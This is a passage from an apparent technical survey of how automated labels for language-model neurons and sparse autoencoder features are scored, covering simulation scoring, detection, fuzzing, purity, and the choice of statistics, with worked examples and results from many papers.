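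The reply succeeds for screening, but only on the kind of text where somebody has checked the rates. An auditor who applies the feature to a new model or a new type of conversation is relying on an assumption about why it worked, so the causal question matters again. It always matters for the claim about use, which is that something in the model helps cause its deceptions. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* makes a helpful distinction between validating a test and evaluating a theory, which is judged partly on its explanatory power. An auditor can show that a feature is a good screening tool without settling how models represent deception, as long as nobody later cites the screening result as proof of how they represent it.

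### How one framework grades SAE features

The website Mechanistic Validity adapts such ideas to claims about the insides of neural networks. It names no author or institution, so its verdicts can be judged only by the reasoning it gives. *The Five Validity Types*, published on the site, divides the evidence into construct, measurement, internal, external and interpretive validity, and ranks claims in tiers from "Proposed" to "Validated". According to the site, no published paper on the inner mechanisms of models has reached the top tier.

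Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features applies 27 criteria to the typical feature in a dictionary, often with "deception" as the example. Only one criterion gets a clear pass, for stating what level of description the claim belongs to. The overall verdict falls in the two lowest tiers, "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", with the higher of the two reserved for strong features that reappear in other dictionaries and change the model's output when researchers raise them. Six criteria are marked as not tested:

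- whether the feature stays at zero on closely related texts, such as sarcasm or fiction for "deception";
- whether removing it impairs only the behaviour in the label;
- whether raising it changes only that behaviour;
- whether different methods of intervention agree;
- whether its properties hold across layers and across dictionaries trained on different data;
- whether other models have the same feature.

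The usual evidence for a label is the set of passages that activate the feature most strongly. The case study also calls this evidence circular, because the label came from those same passages. It lists other labels that might fit a "deception" feature, such as "formal language plus negation" and "long sentences", and finds that researchers seldom rule out such alternatives.

These grades need some correction. Testing whether the feature fires on deceptive text is circular when the explainer has already seen the passages, but the case study calls every such test circular. Fresh passages can refute a label, and often do. Most of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons scored poorly, which could not have happened if the test guaranteed success. The grade of "not tested" for related texts is also too sweeping for current work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses harder non-firing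 passages, which are a step towards the contrast that the site calls for, although they need not include sarcasm or fiction. The case study gives no count of papers to support its claims about what researchers rarely do.

The larger difficulty is that the standard in Mechanistic Validity is too strict for some labels. Mechanistic Validity presents a framework designed for claims that a certain component carries out a certain computation in a certain model, and it holds that a claim is only as strong as its weakest dimension. That standard is reasonable for the claim that a model uses a feature to deceive. But the claim that the feature fires on deceptive texts implies nothing about other models or the effects of an intervention, so a lack of evidence on those points does not weaken it. Messick was also more permissive, since he required convergent and discriminant evidence but no particular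 form of it.

Even with those allowances, the complaint about specificity still applies, including to modest uses of a label. Three of the six untested criteria concern whether a feature responds to, or affects, one thing and not closely related things. This is easy to test for inputs. A researcher can collect a few hundred passages of sarcasm, fiction and honest reporting about fraud, run them through the model, and count how often the "deception" feature fires.

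## Scoring a label by predicting activations

Someone who knows what a feature responds to should be able to predict its activations on new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test, known as simulation scoring, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their OpenAI study labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers were still using versions of the test in 2026.

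### From passages to predictions

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team began by running GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recording every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then took the five excerpts with the highest activations on any single token. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI study's data, reports that showing the explainer more excerpts did not significantly improve scores, and that including tokens with lower activations made scores worse.

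The explainer, GPT-4, received these excerpts with one token per line, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt also contained worked examples for other neurons.

Text chopped up this way is hard to follow, and Lee and colleagues tried simpler prompts. One showed the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with high activations, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 to 959 tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as the simulator, this prompt raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as the explainer, changing the prompt made no significant difference, so the original format mainly hurt the weaker model.

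The simulator, again GPT-4, receives the label and a new excerpt in the same layout, but with the word "unknown" in place of every activation. It doesn't have to write anything. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can therefore go to the position of each "unknown" and read off the probability that the model gave to a 0, a 1 or any other number up to 10. If $p_t(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$ at token $t$, the predicted activation is the weighted average

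$$s_t=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10}k\,p_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10}p_t(k)}$$

Suppose the simulator assigns a probability of 60% to 0, 10% to 5 and 30% to 10. The prediction is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.5, which reflects the simulator's uncertainty better than a single guess would. A single pass over the excerpt gives a prediction for every token. The method requires access to the simulator's probabilities. Lee and colleagues could not get these for GPT-4 through OpenAI's public interface, so they used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as the simulator.

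*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two kinds of test set in the OpenAI study. One consisted of five random excerpts. Many neurons fire so rarely that they may not fire in any of these, leaving nothing to correlate. The other set therefore added five excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly, although this biased the set somewhat towards strong activations.

### The correlation and what it ignores

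Let $a_t$ be the real activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ the predicted one, with $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ their averages over all the tokens in the test set. The score is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2\;\sum_t(s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

It is 1 when the points $(s_t, a_t)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when the two sets of numbers have no linear relationship. Here is an example with six tokens:

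| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated prediction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first two rows both average 1.67. The numerator is 63.3, and the two sums under the root are 51.3 and 83.3, so $r = 63.3/\sqrt{51.3\times 83.3} = 0.97$. Multiplying every prediction by ten leaves $r$ at 0.97, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten. Adding the same amount to every prediction also leaves $r$ unchanged.

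This is convenient because the simulator's scale from 0 to 10 is unrelated to the neuron's units. When researchers need predictions in those units, they *calibrate* them by finding the straight-line conversion that best fits the real activations. In the example, the best conversion multiplies each prediction by 0.76 and adds 0.4, which gives the last row of the table. The calibrated predictions explain a share $r^2$ of the variance in the real activations, which is 94% here. A score of 0.8 would explain 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.15 about 2%.

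Weak activations hardly affect the score. The simulator in the example completely missed the weaker of the neuron's two firings and still scored 0.97. If it had caught the weak firing and missed the strong one, by predicting 10 on the fifth token and 0 everywhere else, it would have scored 0.05. This may be why labels scored worse when the explainer also saw lower activations, since such labels have to cover firings that barely affect the score.

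False alarms lower the score. If the simulator had predicted 10 on the sixth token as well as the third, the score would have dropped to 0.56. But a label that is too broad causes false alarms only if the test set includes text that triggers them. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "stop" is too broad, yet a simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

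### What the 2023 study found

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, report an average score of 0.151 for GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that some rules that never see the label do better than GPT-4's simulator. About 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. Average scores were lower in deeper layers and for larger subject models.

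Contractors also wrote labels, and these were better than GPT-4's. Scores rose when the explainer was more capable, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them. These comparisons are more than three years old, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would compare with people.

A high score could in principle come from a label that only another language model can understand. To rule this out, the team also asked people to judge labels. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that people preferred the labels with higher scores. This makes it less likely that high scores come from labels people can't understand, but a person can prefer a label without being able to predict activations from it.

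The study also had a more expensive test, called ablation scoring. While GPT-2 XL runs, researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulator's calibrated predictions and measure how much the model's output changes. For comparison, they replace the activations with the neuron's average. The score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m_s(x),\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m_\mu(x),\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

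Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output probabilities on a text $x$, $m_s(x)$ is those with the predictions in place, and $m_\mu(x)$ is those with the average in place. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average. The scale of the predictions matters this time, because setting a neuron to 10 instead of 8 changes the output too much.

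Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable stand-in for ablation scoring. Even the ablation score tests only what a label implies about the neuron's inputs. It gives more weight to the activations that matter for the output, but a label can get a perfect score without mentioning the neuron's effect on the output.

In another experiment, the team looked for combinations of neurons that are easier to label than single ones. They started from a random direction in layer 10, labelled it, adjusted the direction to raise the label's score, and repeated the process. The final directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could evidently write high-scoring labels for suitable features, so the low scores of ordinary neurons were not all due to a weak explainer. But the search optimised the same score used to judge the results,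 and it could find directions that the model does not use.

Real neurons have no known correct label, so the team also built 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known meaning. Lee and colleagues later used the puzzles to compare prompts. They had GPT-4 label each puzzle three times, then used a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers to measure how close the labels were to the known meanings. The average similarity was 0.856 with OpenAI's original prompt and 0.866 with the plain-text one. We can't tell from these figures how many puzzles GPT-4 solved, because similarities on this measure tend to be high anyway. Even for randomly chosen neurons, most of which nobody has explained well, labels from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a similarity above 0.81.

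### A stricter test of the best labels

OpenAI said that a score of at least 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of what activates the neuron most strongly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 labels at random from those that scored at least 0.8 and treated each as a claim that the neuron fires on all the text the label describes and on nothing else.

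They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a label and put each one in a sentence. To find text the label might have missed, they searched a large corpus for places where the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fits the label. A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and the researchers removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. They counted any activation above zero as firing.

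On average, neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their labels (the precision), and 50% of their firings were on text that fitted (the recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled "color-related words", fired in a sentence about shades of violet and pink but not on "magenta". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 for the labels and zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so the labels contained information about their neurons.

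A simple classifier trained on the activations of 16 neurons with similar labels raised F1 to 0.73. But a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so the labels added little with that many neurons.

These error rates are high for the top-scoring 0.6% of labels, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a label is nearly always right. Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of -0.1 with the simulation score. This doesn't show that simulation scores are uninformative, because all of the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear. Huang and colleagues tested no labels with low scores, so their results don't show whether a label at 0.8 is usually better than one at 0.2. Running the same test on labels from the whole range would answer that question.

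The results also disagree partly because the two tests weight words and activations differently. In a simulation score, strong activations dominate and common words matter more than rare ones. In the test by Huang and colleagues, every phrase on GPT-3.5's list has the same weight, and a barely positive activation on an unrelated word counts as much against the label as a strong one. A label that describes a neuron's strongest activations can therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second.

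Huang and colleagues give an example of how a faulty label can get a perfect score. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about half of the text it covers. The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the error shows up only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability of this is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$ for small $p$. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time. Writing test sentences from the label, as Huang and colleagues did, would reveal the error because half of the sentences would contain "2001".

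Some of the errors may come from ambiguous wording in the labels. For example, it is unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that the neuron will fire on a question mark. Similarly, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta, and more than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's data contain the phrase "related to". Two judges could interpret the same label differently and give it different scores.

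The same study tested whether labels point to the neurons that the model uses. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly completes both "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". While the model processes the second sentence, researchers replace a neuron's activation with the one it had on the first. If this neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on tasks such as converting units, choosing the tense of a verb and naming capital cities. The concepts in these tasks appeared in 27% of labels, including many with low scores. In each layer, the researchers swapped the activations of groups of neurons, which they chose by the scores of GPT-4's labels for the concept, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test sentences.

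Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where the labels beat chance. Choosing by activations worked far better on every task, though it had the advantage of using the test sentences themselves. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely produced 80% of the whole layer's effect. Some neurons clearly mattered more than others, and choosing by label mostly missed them.

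Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's answer in the way a label would predict, however the researchers chose the neuron. The problem may partly be trying to explain single neurons. The labels also described only what activates a neuron, not its effects, so the swaps are good evidence against using these labels to choose which neurons to edit, but weak evidence about whether the labels describe inputs correctly. Both of Huang and colleagues' tests used labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for the neurons of one old model, and the error rates they found do not carry over to newer explainers or to SAE features.

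### Trained simulators

Prompting a large model to act as a simulator is slow, which became a bottleneck once researchers wanted to write many labels for each neuron and keep the best. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, chose labels this way for all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To make this practical, they trained a copy of the same Llama model as a small simulator that reads a label and a passage and outputs a number from 0 to 10 at each token.

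Training a simulator requires accurate labels, which the simulator is meant to help find. Choi and colleagues dealt with this in two rounds. They trained a first simulator on about 2,100 neurons, with labels drawn at random from the explainer's proposals. They then used it to pick the best label for each of another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those neurons and their chosen labels.

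For one neuron, a proposed label about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron responds to spelling, and an explainer that wrote only one label could easily have produced the wrong one. But trying more labels also raises the best score, and Choi and colleagues found that the increase follows a power law. So an average score is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels were tried.

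Choi and colleagues scored labels for 100 neurons. Labels from a version of GPT-4o mini that they had trained as an explainer averaged 0.61, and labels by a human expert averaged 0.55, though the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert about three. When they rescored the same labels with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the simulator, prompted as Bills and colleagues had prompted GPT-4, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The order stayed the same, but changing the simulator lowered both averages by more than 0.2, several times the gap between the explainer and the expert. Researchers therefore can't sensibly compare scores from papers that used different simulators, especially if the test passages also differ. Choi and colleagues tested each label on 20 of the passages that activated the neuron most strongly and only five random ones.

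They also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between labels and activations that no human reader would see, and would then give high scores to labels that people can't use. They suggest collecting predictions from people and training the simulator to match those.

This risk grows when the score is also the goal of training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes using a simulator trained in the same way to search for the label that correlates best with each feature. The winning labels are then used to train an explainer, which receives the feature's direction as input instead of example passages. Transluce has published a simulator for this purpose. If the simulator makes a systematic mistake, the explainer is likely to learn it.

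*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the score as a goal, but does not train an explainer. It splits a neuron's behaviour into several meanings, writes a label for each, and repeatedly rewrites each label in response to its score. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, where it found about two meanings per neuron, rewriting raised the average score from 0.517 to 0.619. These scores are not directly comparable with those for single labels, because fitting each label to its own group of strongly activating passages is easier than finding one label for everything a neuron does.

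### One number for a whole passage

Some recent versions of simulation use one prediction for each text instead of one for each token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses Gemini Flash as the simulator. Its method description refers to predictions for each token, but the prompt calls for one number from 0 to 10 for each text, and the score is the correlation across texts. Because the simulator writes out its answers, researchers don't need its probabilities and can use almost any model. Both methods are called simulation, but this score, unlike the original, would not penalize a label that identifies the right passages but the wrong words in them.

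For images, simulators usually predict one activation per image. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) adapted simulation to image classifiers. Its simulator is SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and the predicted activation is the probability that the image contains what the label names. *LINE* (2026) uses the same simulator to score labels for vision models. In models that handle both text and images, researchers can also predict activations for individual text tokens and parts of the image. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write the labels and predict activations on text tokens, and a separate visual simulator to predict activations on parts of the image.

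Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, the ones explainers usually see. They switched off each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded the effect on the classifier's performance for every image in a standard collection. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, 0.2% of the collection, accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect on average. The top 10% of images accounted for less than a third. They therefore score labels on images from the whole range of activations. The proportions may differ in language models, but researchers could measure them the same way, by switching off one feature at a time.

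## Yes-or-no tests and the choice of statistic

An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so a label can predict little about it beyond whether it fires. Paulo and colleagues argue that a judge could capture most of the variation in such a feature by predicting its average positive value where the label fits and zero everywhere else. They therefore replaced the simulator's numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions, which are cheaper to ask. The same answers can produce a score of 0.9995 or 0.50, depending on the statistic used to summarize them.

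### Detection, fuzzing and purity

The yes-or-no test in the return-and-reversal example, where the judge decides whether each passage makes the feature fire, is called *detection*. Paulo and colleagues gave their judge, usually Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, five shuffled passages at a time, and it returned a list of five ones and zeros. For each feature they used 100 passages that make it fire, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activations, and 100 that don't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) writes the detection score as plain accuracy:

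$$DS=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(c)=y(c)\}$$

Here $C$ is the set of test passages, $y(c)$ is 1 if the feature fires on any token of passage $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y(c)$ is the judge's answer. When the feature fires on half of the passages, guessing scores about 0.5.

A judge can do well at detection without identifying which word made the feature fire. *Fuzzing* tests whether the judge can match the label to specific tokens. The researchers mark some tokens in each passage, either the ones on which the feature fires or others, and the judge decides whether the label describes every marked token. For a label about the tight-end position in American football, the right answer is yes if "tight end" is marked, and no if "about" and "men" are marked in a sentence about coaches.

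Fuzzing has the opposite weakness. It can give a high score to a label that describes the right words but says too little about their context. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a label about verbs that connect a subject to further details, typically in formal or descriptive prose. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The judge could match the label to the marked "is" in "this is technically correct syntax", but without the marks it failed to pick out the right passages from the many that contain such verbs.

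Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing labels on 100 passages per feature. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, detection costs $5,500 per 100,000 features and fuzzing costs $6,200. Simulation costs $31,500 if researchers can read the judge's probabilities, and $219,100 if the judge has to write out a number for every token. Prices change, but the ratios mostly reflect how many tokens the judge reads and writes.

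Fuzzing and detection don't measure quite the same thing as simulation. Across 800 labels, with Llama as the judge, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels described particular passages. These ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The comparison may favour fuzzing, because the top rating was for labels that describe "the activation of the tokens", which is close to what fuzzing tests.

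*Purity* reverses the direction of the test and measures how well the feature picks out text that fits the label. It comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, whose judge was GPT-4o mini. The judge rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept in the label, and the researchers discard the ambiguous 1s. They then sort the remaining passages by the feature's activation and compute the average precision:

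$$AP=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

For each activation threshold $j$, the precision $p_j$ is the share of passages above the threshold that fit the label, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting passages that lie above it. Suppose four passages are ranked from strongest to weakest activation, and all but the third fit the label. Precision is 1 at the first two fitting passages and 3/4 at the last. Purity is the average of these values, (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. Purity falls if the feature also fires strongly on unrelated text.

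The judge rates each passage once, so measuring purity should take about as much compute as detection for the same number of passages. But uninformative labels can have high purity. If a feature sorted the passages at random, its purity would roughly equal the share of passages that fit the label. If the label is "English text" and all the passages are in English, purity is 1 whatever the feature does.

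### Comparing two vectors

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that nearly all such scores have the same form. Each score is a function $s(a,c)$ of two vectors computed over a list of test items, which can be tokens, passages or images. The vector $a$ holds the feature's activation on each item, and $c$ holds the probability that the label's concept is present in each item, according to a person, a model or an annotated dataset. This form separates the choice of statistic from the choice of judge and test items, although papers usually change all three at once.

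They illustrate the choice with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron that fires only on pets has $a=(1,1,1,0,0,0)$. Recall, the share of the neuron's firings that fit the label, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of pictures fitting the label on which the neuron fires, is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the label fits, divided by the number where the neuron fires, the label fits, or both. Of these four labels, only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

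Many studies have shown human raters only the passages or images that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so an overly broad label would pass, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

The choice matters more when a feature fires rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 10,000 tokens. One label is too broad and fits those 10 tokens plus 10 others. Another is too narrow and fits only 5 of the 10.

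| Statistic | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on firing tokens and the accuracy on the rest. For the broad label this is (10/10 + 9,980/9,990)/2 = 0.9995, even though the label is wrong about half of the tokens it covers. The 9,980 easy tokens hide the ten errors. F1 and IoU leave out the tokens where the feature is silent and the label doesn't fit, so they are 20/30 and 10/20. The correlation does include them, but they don't inflate it:

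$$r=\frac{10\times 9{,}980-10\times 0}{\sqrt{20\times 10\times 9{,}990\times 9{,}980}}=0.71$$

A detection test measures balanced accuracy when it uses equal numbers of passages that make the feature fire and random passages that don't, because each group contributes half of the answers. A label can therefore get a high detection score even if most of the text it covers doesn't make the feature fire.

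Oikarinen and colleagues used the two kinds of error to test the statistics themselves. They started with the correct label for a neuron, so that $c$ marked the right items. In the *missing-labels test*, they changed a random half of the ones in $c$ to zeros. In the *extra-labels test*, they added ones at random until there were twice as many. A sound statistic should fall in both tests. To pass, it had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons, both in simulations and in real vision and language models.

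Only five of the 18 statistics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision when items are ranked by the judge's ratings and those on which the feature fires count as correct. AUC, which failed, is the chance that the judge rates a random item on which the feature fires higher than a random item on which it doesn't.

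The middle columns of the next table give the percentage of real neurons for which each statistic fell as it should. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons whose function is known, mostly in the final layers of classifiers, where each neuron represents a known class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the others. The result is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

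| Statistic | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random items | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

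Correlation has both the best result on known neurons and the worst in the table, depending on how the researchers chose the items. For the last row, half of the items came from the top 0.2% of activations and half were random. OpenAI and Anthropic used this kind of mixture in their simulation scores. The earlier example shows why it fails. If the ten firing tokens are mixed with ten random tokens from the rest, there is only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten that the broad label wrongly covers. Without them, the broad label gets a perfect correlation. The mixture therefore makes correlation measure something close to recall, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in labels with top simulation scores.

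Passing both tests doesn't make a statistic good for every purpose. Cosine similarity changes if a constant is added to every activation, and F1 and IoU depend on the threshold for firing. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from the hidden-layer neurons that people want to explain. The broad and narrow labels above tie on F1, IoU and correlation, so a researcher who wants to improve a label also needs its precision and recall.

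### Rare features and imperfect judges

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that a judge given a certain label says yes to 90% of the passages that make the feature fire (its *sensitivity*) and no to 95% of those that don't (its *specificity*). It scores 92.5% on a balanced detection test. But if the feature fires on one passage in a thousand, false alarms far outnumber the correct yes answers, as they did for the "deception" feature. Among 100,000 passages, the judge says yes to 90 that make the feature fire and 4,995 that don't, so only 1.8% of its yes answers are right.

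The judge's specificity would have to be about 99.91% for half of its yes answers to be right. Testing it on 100 non-firing passages can't establish that. Even if the judge got all 100 right, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and at that rate 97% of its yes answers would be wrong.

The false alarms could come from an overly broad label or from the judge's errors, so these results don't prove that the label is bad. With this judge, even a perfect label would have an F1 of only 0.03 at the feature's natural frequency. The statistics that reveal overly broad labels therefore require a far more accurate judge than a balanced test does.

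Human judges have the same problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues found in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers were wrong about 13% of the time when asked whether an image contained a clear concept such as a lizard. If one image in a hundred shows a lizard, a worker who looks at 100 images will wrongly report a lizard in about 13 of them and correctly report at most one.

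To fix this, they collect several ratings per image and combine them using Bayes' rule, accounting for how rare the concept is. Suppose 1% of images show a lizard and three workers rate one image. The probability that it shows a lizard is only 6% if two say yes and one says no, but 75% if all three say yes. A majority vote would count the image as a lizard in both cases.

The same study corrects the bias from choosing items with high activations. It oversamples images that are likely to matter, then multiplies each image's contribution by $p/q$, where $p$ is its chance of selection under uniform sampling and $q$ is its actual chance. An image that is twenty times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling therefore counts one-twentieth as much. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the images, and combining ratings by Bayes' rule cut the number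 of ratings by a further factor of about five. Together they reduced the estimated cost of the whole evaluation from $108,000 to $720. The neurons were from vision models, but the correction doesn't depend on the kind of item, so tests on text could use it too.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Yes-or-no tests do catch large errors of scope. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer was given only a feature's strongest passages and wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things. The label did not cover "buff" and "Buffy", which also activated the feature, and it scored 0.74 on detection. A label written from the whole range of activations covered those words and scored 0.93. For another feature, the whole range led the explainer to write a vague label about words near prepositions and articles. That label scored 0.54, while one about food and leftovers,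 written from the strongest passages, scored 0.89.

Smaller errors of scope are harder to catch, especially in labels that are slightly too broad. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random non-firing passage is usually about something unrelated. As Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, such passages can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in a certain context. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automated labels tend to be too broad, and try to refute them with sentences that closely resemble the firing ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label against up to 50 random non-firing passages and up to 50 harder ones, and reports the two results separately. The result on the harder passages is more informative, because the paper uses AUC, which does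 little to reveal overly broad labels when the non-firing passages are random.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, objects that even an accurate label may fail to single out its feature. Experts had hand-labelled 722 features from two small models with only 235 distinct labels, and had called 101 features "plural nouns". In their notes on some of these features, they mentioned restrictions, such as algebra or scientific text, that the labels left out. McCann proposes giving the judge pairs of passages, one on which only the labelled feature fires and one on which only a similar feature fires, and counting how often the judge rates the labelled feature's passage higher. A label equally true of both features would score about 0.5.

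This would be a good test for someone choosing between neighbouring features, though McCann has not yet run it with a model as the judge. The objection is weaker against labels in general. "Plural nouns" describes what a feature responds to, and doesn't imply that no other feature does. The 101 features are also spread over two models and many layers, so some duplication is expected. McCann's less demanding alternative, dividing a detection score by the number of features that share the label, would cut the score of a correct "plural nouns" label by a factor of 101, but rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" would restore the score.

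Generated test items tend to produce the opposite error. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test labels for neurons in image classifiers by giving the label to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. They compare the neuron's activations on the generated images, $A_1$, with those on a control set of ordinary photographs, $A_0$:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

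This is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image does. It differs from the AUC in the table above because here the images are sorted by activation. Kopf and colleagues also report the difference between the average activations for the two sets of images, divided by the standard deviation in the control set.

*CoSy* tested its method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In four classifiers, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49. The paper then compared three methods of labelling hidden neurons. An older one, MILAN, did little better than chance, with average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65. These low scores may be partly due to the image generator, which may be unable to draw some of MILAN's labels properly, such as "white areas". *LINE* still used CoSy as a benchmark in 2026.

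Oikarinen and colleagues object that this method favours labels that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires on all cats, 1% of the control photographs show cats, and the label is "black cat". The generated black cats activate the neuron more than the 99% of control photographs without cats, and about as much as the 1% with them. The AUC is therefore about 0.995, the same as for the correct label "cat". CoSy treats every control photograph as an example without the concept, although some of them contain it. Any statistic that is little affected by these missing labels will also be little affected by a label that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated items and recall on natural ones, as Huang and colleagues did for text.

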